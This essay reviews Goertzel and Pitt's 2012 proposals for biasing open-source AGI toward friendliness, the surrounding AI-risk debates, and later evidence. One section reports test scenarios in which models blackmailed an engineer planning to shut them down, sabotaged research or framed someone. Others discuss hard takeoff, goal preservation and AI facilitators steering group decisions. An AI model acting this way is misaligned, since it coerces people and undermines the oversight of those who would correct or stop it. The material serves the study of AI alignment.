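# Goertzel and Pitt's "Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness" (2012): the proposals and what became of them

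## What did Goertzel and Pitt propose for making AGI friendly?

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, a paper by Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt, appeared in the Journal of Evolution and Technology in February 2012. It is about how the builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make it more likely to treat people well. An AGI is an AI system with broad ability at or above the human level, unlike a program that does one job, such as ranking search results.

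Goertzel trained as a mathematician. His CV (Goertzel, 2021) lists 16 books, about 150 refereed papers, and his positions as chair of the OpenCog Foundation and the Artificial General Intelligence Society. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (2011), which he and Pitt wrote with six colleagues, gives Pitt's affiliation as Hong Kong Polytechnic University. Both men worked on OpenCog, an open-source AGI project that began in 2008, and most of the examples in "Nine Ways" come from it. OpenCog combines several learning and reasoning programs with a knowledge store called the AtomSpace, a network with weighted links.

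The capital F in "Friendliness" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI*, used the term for advanced AI that acts with human benefit in mind. Some researchers hoped to prove in advance that a given design would be Friendly. Goertzel and Pitt think nobody will manage that for a mind far more capable than ours, and they set themselves a smaller task, which they call biasing the odds: building systems that are "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly". They add that the size of the bias seems impossible to estimate. The paper contains no experiment and no formal model, so its nine proposals are design advice with arguments attached:

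1. Build the AGI so that it can acquire every kind of ethical knowledge people have, and integrate the kinds.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, at a level that suits its stage of development.
3. Give it a stable hierarchy of goals.
4. Keep the early stages of self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link it tightly to the Global Brain, meaning people, computers and the internet regarded as one information-processing system.
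6. Help people with opposed views to reach a deep consensus.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics in step.
9. Develop advanced AGI sooner, not later.

Five of these (1, 2, 3, 4 and 7) concern the design and upbringing of the machine itself. The following example is not from the paper, but its setting is. OpenCog's developers were using the system to run characters in a video game, a project that Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues had presented a few months earlier in *Integrative General Intelligence for Controlling Game AI in a Minecraft-Like Environment* (2011). Suppose one of these characters is running low on energy, and another player has a supply nearby but is looking the other way. Taking the supply would end the shortage at once. What would the designers have to put into the character for it to ask first?

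### Six kinds of memory

The first proposal starts from psychology. Human ethical judgment draws on several faculties at once, which Goertzel and Pitt sort by the kinds of memory psychologists distinguish. Each kind of memory holds its own kind of ethical knowledge. The right-hand column below applies this scheme to the illustration.

| Kind of memory | Ethical knowledge tied to it | The character short of energy |
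|---|---|---|
| Episodic (past events) | Judging a situation by similar earlier ones | Retrieves the time it took a player's tools and got a scolding |
| Sensorimotor (sensation and movement) | Feeling what others feel by mirroring their reactions | Mirrors the distress of a player who once ran out of energy |
| Declarative (facts and statements) | Rational judgment | Infers that using someone's supply requires consent |
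| Procedural (skills) | Ethical habit, from imitation and reinforcement | Asks first, because it has practised asking first |
| Attentional (what to focus on) | Giving ethical considerations enough attention at the right time | Registers that the supply has an owner, despite the shortage |
| Intentional (goals) | Managing one's own goals, such as when ends justify means | Weighs a full charge against a theft |

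Goertzel had worked out most of this for a talk at Yale, and his blog post *AGI, Ethics, Cognitive Synergy and Ethical Synergy* (2009) has the first five rows. The 2012 paper added intentional memory. Both versions are based on the idea of "cognitive synergy", which is that learning processes belonging to different kinds of memory should help one another. Goertzel and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis about intelligence in general.

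Goertzel and Pitt then describe how OpenCog could handle each kind of knowledge. For declarative knowledge, programmers could seed the AtomSpace with ethical rules, or the system could mine them from the episodes it remembers, and probabilistic logic would extend the rules to new cases. For sensorimotor knowledge, a perceptual interface would play the role of mirror neurons, the brain cells that respond to another's action much as they do to one's own. When the interface registered another agent's emotion, it would push that emotion into OpenCog's focus of attention. Procedural knowledge would consist of small programs that had worked well in similar ethical situations and could guide the writing of new ones. The attentional networks fade slowly, so Goertzel and Pitt hope that good early patterns might resist bad later ones.

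Goertzel and Pitt hold that a mature mind balances all six. In an earlier theory, Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj had called for uniting only reasoning about justice, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg studied, with empathy, which Carol Gilligan put at the centre of moral development. The newer version is richer, but it leaves "balance" undefined. If the character's rule about consent conflicts with a habit of grabbing whatever lies nearby, the scheme provides no way to decide which should prevail. Goertzel and Pitt present these six parts as one possible division and expect other models of the mind to suggest others.

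### Teaching in stages

An AGI with the capacity for ethical knowledge still has to be taught, so the second proposal pairs each kind of memory with a way of communicating. A teacher can show pictures, act out scenes, explain in words, demonstrate an action, point at something, or state outright what they are trying to do. Goertzel and Pitt want teachers to use all of these and to fit the lesson to the pupil's stage. An AGI that has not yet learned to share with its peers would get little from a lecture on the abstract nature of justice, because it could not connect the lecture to anything else in its memory.

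The paper's appendix describes four stages of ethical development. A *pre-ethical* mind has erratic empathy and no consistent regard for others. A *conventional* mind understands the Golden Rule, fairness and the idea of law, and empathizes best with those who resemble it. A *mature* mind organizes its principles into a coherent system and uses reason to extend empathy to unfamiliar people, or to hold empathy back. An *enlightened* mind gives up moral certainty, stays open to changing its deepest beliefs, and recognizes that nobody operates at this level all the time. The theory draws on work about human moral development, and the paper gives no evidence that a machine would pass through the same stages. Goertzel kept the general idea in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), which ties an AGI's ethics to its cognitive maturity and to the interactions it has while growing up.

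In the game, the teacher is a human player in the same world. If the character takes the supply, the teacher might reproach it and explain that the owner needed that energy and had no say in losing it. When the teacher later runs short too, they might ask before borrowing, where the character can see. Goertzel and Pitt insist that teachers follow their own principles where the AGI can observe them, because otherwise their behaviour will contradict what they have taught it. Bugaj and Goertzel had put the worry more strongly in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*. They expected early AGIs to learn largely by imitation, which would make antisocial human companions one of the most likely sources of bad behaviour.

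The plan has OpenCog begin with a bias toward seeking its teacher's approval, which leaves a gap. A character with that bias may learn that theft is wrong, or only that stealing in front of the teacher is a mistake, and it would behave the same way in class in either case.

### A modern test of ethical instruction

The paper reports no trial of its curriculum. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describe experiments on the closely related question of which kinds of ethical instruction carry over to situations the lessons did not cover. They worked independently of Goertzel and Pitt and on a different kind of system. Claude is a large language model, a network that learns by predicting text, and it lacks OpenCog's separate memories and explicit goals.

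The study was meant to fix a problem that had appeared in fictional test scenarios. In one, a model working as an agent reads company emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same study, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

Most of the comparisons used another model, Claude Sonnet 4, and averaged three tests of this type, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, totaling 30 million tokens (the word fragments such models process). This lowered the rate only to 15%. Next they had the model produce its examples under extra instructions,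 such as to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. In the new examples, the AI still declined but also reasoned about its values. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

The researchers' best material was much less like the test. In it, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as the 85 million. Quality mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

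The advice data also improved results on a broader automated audit, while training on cases like the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on such cases and almost never blackmailed anyone. But much like the game character who behaves while the teacher is watching, it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They also compared models with and without this kind of training through a further round of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the models that had it stayed ahead.

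The results are encouraging for one part of the second proposal. Goertzel and Pitt wanted teachers to give reasons along with reward and reproach, and in the study reasons mattered more than examples of good conduct alone. The gains from documents, conversations and reinforcement learning also added up, which fits the idea of teaching through many channels. The study offers less support for the developmental stages. Kutasov and colleagues did not sort their lessons by the pupil's maturity, and fairly abstract documents about principles worked well. But Claude had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so perhaps it was never the ungrounded beginner that the 2012 paper had in mind. The study also did not test whether an AI needs six kinds of ethical memory, because no version of the model had them. The researchers warn that a score of zero on their tests does not rule out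 harmful action elsewhere, and they do not know whether the methods will keep working on more capable models.

### Goals that stay put

Goertzel and Pitt's advice up to this point is to copy people, but for motivation they recommend an explicit goal system, which people do not have. They argue that human goals are mostly a convenient way to describe what people do, since people drop goals, pursue several that conflict, and are often wrong about which ones they are following. In an AGI with an explicit goal system, the designers would write one or more top goals, the AGI would use its own intelligence to derive subgoals from them, and pursuing these goals would govern a large share of what it does.

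Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that human brains demonstrably support moderately ethical behaviour, while no new design has been shown to do the same. They give two reasons not to copy human motivation anyway. First, people with great power and no oversight often abuse it, so a far more powerful being with human motives is not an attractive prospect. Second, they think much of human empathy comes from having a body and having had parents, down to the way people synchronise their breathing. A human-like motivational system in a plastic robot or a chat window would no longer be very human, so the designers would be building something artificial either way. This seems right, but it only removes the case for copying humans and gives little reason to expect the explicit system to turn out well.

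For stability, Goertzel and Pitt suggest defining each top goal through a network of related concepts rather than as a single number to keep above a threshold. If something deleted the goal, the surrounding concepts would still have much the same influence. One of the top goals should be to understand the other top goals better, so that the system can find a balance when they conflict. But if the surrounding concepts give a goal its meaning, a system that keeps the goal may still change its meaning as it learns, a risk the paper touches on only lightly.

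OpenCog's actual goals in 2012 were much more modest. They came from the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory, in which behaviour serves a set of demands. These included energy; certainty, which leads a character to explore and predict its world; and affiliation, the demand for company and attention. In *OpenPsi*, Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2013) ran a model based on this theory on a virtual robot in a Minecraft-like world. They tried three scenarios, none of which tested ethics, and found that the emotions that emerged suited the circumstances quite well.

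With only these three demands, the hungry character would probably steal. Low energy produces the subgoal of getting a supply, and the nearest supply belongs to someone else. The demand for certainty has no bearing on the theft. The demand for affiliation counts against it only if stealing would lose the character company, and the owner is looking the other way. Goertzel and Pitt concede that they had not chosen these demands to promote Friendliness, and that something socially responsible would have to temper a demand like energy. If the designers add a top goal of respecting other players' interests and rank it above energy, the plan to steal conflicts with a higher goal, and the character has a reason to ask, trade, or look elsewhere. But a system that balances its goals might still steal when its energy gets low enough, depending on weights that nobody had worked out.

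Goertzel and Pitt admit that an explicit goal system provides "no guarantee" that the AGI will pursue the goals written in it, because other processes in the system may push its behaviour the opposite way. OpenCog's design also allows "spontaneous" activity that serves no explicit goal. They propose checking such activity for harm to the system's other goals, but this protects people only to the extent that those goals already do.

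### Self-improvement in company

All of this would have to survive the AGI's changes to itself. An AGI that understood its own code might improve it, and the improved version might be better at making further improvements, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this ran fast enough, the system might go from roughly human level to superintelligence, far beyond any human in nearly all domains, in days or even minutes. Such a jump is called a hard takeoff. Goertzel and Pitt treat the extreme versions as speculative, because nobody had experimented with this kind of process and it might hit unforeseen bottlenecks or find unforeseen shortcuts.

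Their fourth proposal is to have an AGI interact with people and other AGIs while it improves itself, so that this contact helps shape what it becomes. The more it interacts with them, the less likely it is, "presumably", to develop in an unwanted direction. Goertzel and Pitt remark that this is nearly the opposite of "AI boxing", which is meant to protect the world by keeping an AGI in a closed environment with little outside contact.

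For this to work, the AGI needs a strong built-in motivation to consult others before it changes itself. The fourth proposal therefore depends heavily on the third, because the wish to consult is itself a goal in the code that the AGI is rewriting. Goertzel and Pitt accept that consultation may slow improvement, and they think a lower chance of things going wrong quickly justifies the delay, though it is less clear that a developer in a hurry would agree.

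### A community of AGIs

In their seventh proposal, Goertzel and Pitt follow the AI researcher Steve Omohundro in arguing that a society of AGIs with roughly equal power and similar ethics could correct any member that began to go wrong. In the game, other AI characters would see the theft and perhaps make the thief give the supply back. This depends on their ethics being sound to begin with, because copies of one flawed design that had the same flawed upbringing might not recognize that anything was wrong.

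Correction also depends on the AGIs having equal power. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that a society of AGIs could not protect against a single member that undergoes a hard takeoff while its ethics shift, since the others would be too weak to stop it. Their partial reply is that the runaway AGI would still have to seize resources the others hold, which might give them time to mount something like an immune response. They point to Bitcoin and the file-sharing network BitTorrent as systems that stay healthy as long as most participants behave, but participants in those networks do not suddenly become far more capable than the rest.

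The members would also police one another better if they could inspect each other's goals and plans, because they might then detect wrongdoing before it happened. That favours AGIs that store knowledge explicitly. The extreme case is Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense as logical statements in one standard vocabulary, which would let any copy easily follow another's reasoning. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledge that most AGI researchers doubted such a system could reach general intelligence with the computing power available. OpenCog mixes explicit logic with patterns closer to those in a neural network, and each copy would form its own concepts from experience, some of which could not be expressed briefly in any shared language. The design therefore included a mechanism called Psynese to translate one copy's thoughts into another's mental language, but nobody had built it as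 of 2012.

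## Why did Goertzel disagree with the Singularity Institute?

"Nine Ways" rejects the approach of the Singularity Institute, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded and where Goertzel once worked. In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company Novamente first funded OpenCog, which started from Novamente's code. Goertzel took the title of Director of Research at the institute, though OpenCog was the only research he directed there. His ties to the institute weakened when Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as its leader. After the institute decided that OpenCog was outside its focus, Goertzel gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. By 2012, according to Goertzel and Pitt, the institute had come to prefer closed development, in which a chosen group builds AGI in private.

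Goertzel told most of this story in an October 2010 blog post, which also appeared on the website of IEET, the think tank that publishes the Journal of Evolution and Technology. Commenters on his blog had been telling him they hoped OpenCog would fail, because they thought building an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was much the same as killing everyone. One compared it to committing the Holocaust.

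### The Scary Idea

Goertzel's "Scary Idea" is the claim that progress toward advanced AGI, without a provably safe design, is highly likely to end the human race. He agreed that AGI could wipe people out in the worst case. What he rejected was "highly likely". He had looked for a clear argument for it, found none, and put one together himself from four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
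2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly drift into having little respect for them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. A hard takeoff from anything but a provably Friendly design will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the claim about random minds fairly plausible, though he suspected that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection to other beings. Readers of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, discussed this in a thread named after Goertzel's post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). One commenter argued that a smart enough AGI would cooperate with people because long-term trade with them would be worth more than a quick gain from destroying them. Others replied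 that trading with a weaker partner makes sense only if you can't turn the partner into something more productive, and a superintelligence might get more out of people's atoms than out of their work. This is a good reply, so Goertzel's hunch still needs a reason why the AGI would care about people for their own sake.

Goertzel later gave a stronger answer in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director. He pointed out that nobody is proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build a mind with a roughly human-like architecture and Friendly-looking goals, raise it with care and bring it into society.

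Goertzel answered the argument that human values are fragile by saying that they have always changed and already take many forms, so they must be fairly robust. A LessWrong commenter thought this missed the larger worry, that programmers would underestimate how complicated human values are and never get them into the machine properly. Goertzel did accept that values are complicated. He thought people grasp them mostly through experience and empathy, so he wanted to teach them to an AGI instead of writing them down.

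Goertzel considered a hard takeoff possible but very unlikely until an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. That would leave time to build artificial toddlers, game characters and robot helpers, and to study their ethics. People could then decide what to do next, and he listed pausing AGI development among the options. He also could not say how likely disaster was if a hard takeoff began from a design that seemed Friendly but had not been proven so, because that would depend on features of the AGI that nobody could identify before experimenting. In the meantime, he worried more about malicious people misusing early AGIs, and about the people who would die if AGI were delayed.

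Several people in the LessWrong thread saw a problem with learning by experiment. They pointed out that programmers find most bugs by running their code, and that no test run is safe if the program might rapidly improve itself. Programmers could test the parts separately, but not the whole program. Another commenter warned that too little rigor would end in disaster, while too much would let a less careful competitor finish first.

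A reader who posted the 2012 paper for discussion on LessWrong raised the same problem. The reader doubted that biasing would work if there was a hard takeoff or a serious "hardware overhang", meaning that the available computers are already far more powerful than the first AGI needs, but thought it might work if takeoff was slow or at least did not immediately follow the first AGIs. This seems to be the most damaging objection to the paper, because teaching in stages, consulting people about each change and correcting an AGI that goes wrong all take time, and Goertzel and Pitt do not estimate how much time there will be.

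### Could anyone prove that an AGI is Friendly?

Goertzel and Pitt doubt that anyone can know beforehand that an AGI design is safe, though this would be very useful to know if takeoff might be fast. A proof would probably require dramatic advances in several branches of mathematics. It would also need an exact definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalize human morality. If the proof depended on how the physical world behaves, it would need a formal model of that world too, and physics has no complete and consistent theory to provide one.

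In his IEET post, Goertzel had also sketched GOLEM, a design he considered a possible path to provably safe AGI and closer to that goal than anything the institute had made public. But GOLEM would need far too much computation to build. He suspected that any system that achieves high intelligence with realistic resources will be unpredictable to some degree.

The argument from physics is probably the weakest of these, since engineers routinely rely on approximate models, and a proof that held under reasonable assumptions would still be worth having. One commenter in the 2010 thread took roughly this position. They thought a complete proof was infeasible and as likely to contain mistakes as the program itself, but still wanted researchers to work toward one. The vagueness of Friendliness is a more serious obstacle, including for Goertzel and Pitt, who want an AGI with explicit top goals and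 would have to specify them.

### Mickey Mouse and the question of goals

Muehlhauser opened the 2012 dialogue with a long list of points on which he and Goertzel agreed. Both thought AGI was likely this century and would transform the world, whether takeoff was slow or hard. They also agreed that AGI might destroy humanity or be the best thing that ever happened to it, and that a good result would take careful effort.

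Goertzel and the Singularity Institute disagreed about whether you can infer anything about an agent's goals from its intelligence. Goertzel's working definition of intelligence was the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, which allows for any goal, including reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Yet he felt that this was a stupid goal, somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". The Institute's Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards. A machine with that goal, even one extremely good at achieving it, would have no reason to give it up, because doing so would mean fewer Mickey Mouse shapes.

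Pressed for something more exact, Goertzel suggested that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with such a goal if it could interact freely with the world and revise its top goals from experience. He also doubted that explicit goals could entirely drive any real system, since pursuing them takes so much computation. Less deliberate processes would guide some of its behavior and might pull it away from a silly goal. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. His view also fits awkwardly with the paper he had just published, which recommends stable, explicit goals. If experience can erode a goal that people find silly, he would need a further reason to think it wouldn't also erode a Friendly one.

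In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser and Goertzel discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Goertzel answered that "in principle" hardly matters. He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that intelligence and goals are closely correlated in practice. If someone built a superintelligence to calculate the digits of pi, he expected it to end up doing something less idiotic. One reader objected that plenty of clever people devote themselves to pi without being programmed to. In another comment, a reader argued that the burden of proof lay with anyone who claims that intelligence reveals something about goals.

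Goertzel and Muehlhauser also disagreed about Bostrom's claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as keeping their goals intact. Goertzel thought this assumed something like natural selection among competing AIs. Muehlhauser said it followed from planning itself, because a system that looks for ways to reach its goal will find that such means help and will look for ways around rules that forbid them. Muehlhauser has the better argument, since a system can identify obstacles to its goal without having competitors. But Goertzel was right that showing that a bad combination of intelligence and goals is possible does not show how likely it is.

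Muehlhauser said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. Goertzel was strongly convinced that a well-raised OpenCog would be benevolent, but acknowledged that he could rationally defend only the claim that it might be.

### What if the AGI is raised with care?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk who was working for the institute, tried to supply the missing argument in his draft *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default* (2012). He accepted Goertzel's complaint about random minds and considered the AGI Goertzel wanted to build, which would have Friendly-looking goals and a caring upbringing.

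Sotala assumed that people would lose control of the AGI's behaviour at some point. The outcome would then depend on its actual goals, which are made of concepts. Everyday concepts are hard to define, and human behaviour is consistent with many different versions of them. A machine without human instincts about how to generalize would therefore probably learn concepts slightly different from ours. Sotala thought that even an unusual concept of time might lead an otherwise well-taught AGI to destroy humanity. Its teachers might never notice the difference, because they could not read its concepts directly.

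A commenter asked why a superintelligence would misunderstand an instruction like "make people happy", when map software already takes users where they mean to go. Sotala answered that an AGI is its programming and does not interpret it. People get hungry without first working out what purpose hunger evolved to serve. In the same way, an AGI could know exactly what its designers meant without being motivated to do it.

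Later evidence supports that distinction more than it supports the worry about odd concepts. The Claude models that resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's tests could presumably have explained why it is wrong. Ethical training made them do it much less, which supports Goertzel's view. Sotala's argument shows that a careful upbringing can fail, but it is less convincing as a case that it usually will.

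### Whose values should the machine have?

Yudkowsky proposed to define Friendliness through Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV). An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, and would be guided by the wishes humanity converged on. In 2010, Goertzel proposed an alternative, Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), which skips most of the extrapolation and looks for a compact, consistent set of values close to the ones humanity already has.

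Goertzel and Pitt compare CEV and CAV using the case of Bob Jones, who often has a strong desire to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV leaves out this desire because the person Bob wants to be would reject it. CAV also leaves it out, regardless of Bob's aspiration, because few people share the desire and it does not fit a coherent summary of human values. If many people hated Martians, CAV might keep that hatred, while CEV could still discard it if they wished they were better people.

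By 2012 Goertzel and Pitt preferred the name Coherent Blended Volition (CBV), because readers had taken "aggregation" to mean averaging. A blend combines the most important parts of different views into something new, and the people concerned have to agree that it contains enough of what matters to them. If Bob hates Martians because he fears an invasion, he and a defender of the Martians might agree on a peace treaty with strong defences, which is not halfway between killing the Martians and leaving them alone. Unlike the other two methods, CBV requires that Bob have a say in the result.

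The main difference from CEV is that Goertzel and Pitt wanted people to work out their shared values together, with help from technology. They thought programmers would have to make many subtle judgment calls in choosing one version of CEV over another. They also saw no strong reason to expect humanity's wishes to converge, or to expect people to recognize the result as their own if they did. But people who disagree deeply may not converge in a discussion either, and someone still has to choose who takes part and when a blend is good enough.

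The fifth and sixth proposals involve linking an AGI to the Global Brain, which would let many people train it at once, for instance by playing alongside it in online worlds. The link would also let developers collect people's values through questions, hypothetical cases and public drafting, and use the results to set the AGI's top goals. Goertzel and Pitt cite a precedent from 2007, when the New Zealand police let the public help draft a new policing law on a wiki.

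Goertzel and Pitt realized that the internet of 2012 was poorly suited to working through disagreements. People mostly talked to others like themselves, in very short messages, and search engines showed them what they already found comfortable. The sixth proposal therefore calls for long, moderated exchanges between people who strongly disagree. It is modeled on a method used in South Africa near the end of apartheid, in which opponents explored possible futures together in detail. Goertzel and Pitt also suggest that an AGI could run a Delphi process, in which anonymous experts submit their views, a facilitator summarizes them and points out conflicts, and the experts respond in another round.

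### AI facilitators in practice

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested something quite similar without an AGI. They introduced it in a 2024 study and called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe the procedure in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026). Each member of a small group wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predictions like votes in a ranked-choice election to select statements to show the group. The members then ranked those statements themselves and criticized the winner, and the system wrote revised versions for another vote. Each question took about 15 minutes.

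The experiment in April and May 2023 involved 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, but the groups also ended up less divided than they began. After the round of criticism, the machine's statements gave minority views more than their proportional weight.

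This is good evidence that an AI can help people find wording they can agree on, but weaker evidence for blended values, because people can endorse a statement about the voting age without settling any deeper disagreement. The machine also combines the two approaches that Goertzel and Pitt contrast. It predicts an election by extrapolating slightly from what people prefer, a little like CEV, and the participants then judge the result for themselves.

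A later experiment at Google DeepMind was less encouraging. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had 879 people discuss in groups of three how to divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. The more closely a group agreed, the more its decision counted. In the larger of their two studies, with 675 people, neither of the two styles of AI facilitation they tested significantly increased agreement compared with having no facilitator.

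Participants preferred having the AI anyway, mostly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. The facilitators also shifted some charities' share of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points. The discussions lasted only five minutes, so they are a poor test of the long exchanges that Goertzel and Pitt had in mind. The steering is still a problem for their plan, because an AGI that moderates a debate about what AGIs should value could influence its own future goals, and the people in the debate might trust it more while it did so.

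Goertzel and Pitt also imagined that an AGI could make routine decisions from "personal profiles or shadows of our beliefs" and involve people when an issue was contentious. *Habermolt* (2026) similarly proposes AI representatives that deliberate for people, on the grounds that human attention limits how far ordinary AI mediation can grow. Such stand-ins may agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people in 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. In one comparison of 98 groups, the agents reached full consensus 34 percentage points more often than the people did, or 44 points more often when the models used a reasoning mode. Disputes over values, unlike the puzzle, may have no right answer, but an AGI that relied on such shadows could easily miss the disagreements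 it was supposed to refer to people.

### From proofs to a halt

The institute kept working on formal guarantees for some years after the dialogue. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. That October, in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said his next task was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible. A colleague was developing a probabilistic approach to the foundations of mathematics that had come out of a workshop the year before.

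MIRI later lost confidence that research of this kind would succeed in time. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. By that May, the aim of its communications strategy was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

Goertzel and Pitt argued in 2012 that a ban on AGI would not work. Before what they called an "AGI Sputnik moment", a breakthrough that made human-level AGI look close, governments would be unable to separate AGI research from ordinary, profitable AI. After it, countries would be competing too hard to stop, and cheating would be harder to detect than a nuclear test. A failed ban might also hand the lead to developers who cared less about ethics. Goertzel had told Muehlhauser much the same that spring. He said that a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but that stopping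 someone else's takes either a far stronger argument than the institute had produced or a great deal of hysteria.

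## Did open development work out as the paper hoped?

Goertzel and Pitt expected AGI research to continue whatever governments did, so they cared a great deal about who would do it and who could see the work. The Singularity Institute had come to prefer closed development, but Goertzel and Pitt preferred an open project like Linux, with public code that anyone can improve. OpenCog already worked this way. They called their preference intuitive and did not try to argue for it rigorously.

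### The case for openness

Goertzel and Pitt distrusted elite groups that claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They thought a large and varied public would have better ideas and catch more mistakes. Programmers call the second point Linus's law, after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Outside theorists could also find flaws in the design if they could see it.

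Goertzel and Pitt also doubted that secrecy protects anyone for long. Outsiders might subvert a closed group's leaders or take its work by force, and a member who wanted money or power might defect to another group.

Goertzel and Pitt conceded the obvious risk of openness, that terrorists could copy the code and build something terrible with it. They were somewhat reassured that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public and terrorists made little use of it, apparently because few of them could turn published research into working technology. But they admitted that nobody knew how much protection this lack of skill gave. It probably gives less now, since a capable AI can supply some of the missing skill.

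OpenAI is the best-known example of the capture they feared. When it was starting out, Goertzel noted on his website that it released open-source code but had not committed to staying open in the long term. It later adopted a "capped profit" structure and became one of the leading closed laboratories. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a spring 2026 recruiting post for his new organization, Goertzel described the result as a company attached to a nonprofit "with no money and no teeth". He concluded that if a single faction can capture AGI infrastructure, one very probably will.

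OpenAI's history supports that worry. But OpenAI began as a fairly open project, so it also shows that openness can end when the people in charge no longer want it. An open-source license protects code that is already public but does not require anyone to publish the next version.

Goertzel has also become more confident than the evidence seems to warrant. In 2012 he and Pitt thought it impossible to weigh the risks of open and closed development rigorously. In 2026 he wrote that "a rational analysis pretty quickly indicates" that closed projects in an arms race are much riskier, but he did not give the analysis.

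### Giving ethics time to keep up

The eighth proposal is to advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together. Goertzel and Pitt expected to revise much of their own advice as the technology improved. Ideally, progress would be slow enough for researchers to study each new generation of systems and change their designs before building the next.

One way to enforce this would be an "AGI Nanny", an AGI of at least human-level intelligence with the power to watch and police the world but no inclination to radically modify or copy itself. It would leave most science alone but stop anyone from prematurely developing highly advanced AGI or technologies such as molecular nanotechnology and radical brain enhancement. Once people understood AGI well enough, it would give up control.

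Goertzel and Pitt saw no reason in principle why this could not work, but they saw practical problems. They did not know how a Nanny could come to power ethically, or what would happen if it behaved unpredictably. Building one would also take dramatic advances in AGI, so it could not give people more time before those advances. And if the code were open, a rival team could use the same software to build a rapidly self-improving AGI first.

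The AI Nanny also fits badly with Goertzel and Pitt's distrust of elites, because whoever wrote its goals would decide for everyone what counts as humanity having grown up.

Goertzel and Pitt set the Nanny aside and proposed, as their ninth idea, developing advanced AGI sooner. They argued that because computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, the same idea for an AGI takes longer to develop today than it will in ten years. Weak tools would keep progress slow and leave time for ethics if people started early, whereas waiting could let someone with far more computing power and less concern for ethics rush ahead.

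This partly answers the LessWrong reader who worried about a hardware overhang, because an AGI built early would have less spare computing power to exploit. But the answer holds only if the early project succeeds.

### What happened to OpenCog?

OpenCog's developers used it in humanoid robots, financial systems, genomics, chatbots and a virtual dog that played fetch. According to an overview by OpenCog, by 2024 the commercial projects did not earn enough to cover expenses, and the developers had far more ideas than time or money.

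OpenCog's main code repository collected 25,327 commits, or saved changes, from 164 people, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. One person made about 46% of the commits. By 2021 the developers had moved the most useful parts elsewhere. In a notice on the old repository, OpenCog says that the remaining code is obsolete, that some of it will not compile, and that it is "very far from" AGI. Open Hub's statistics page, *OpenCog Framework*, listed one active contributor in 2026.

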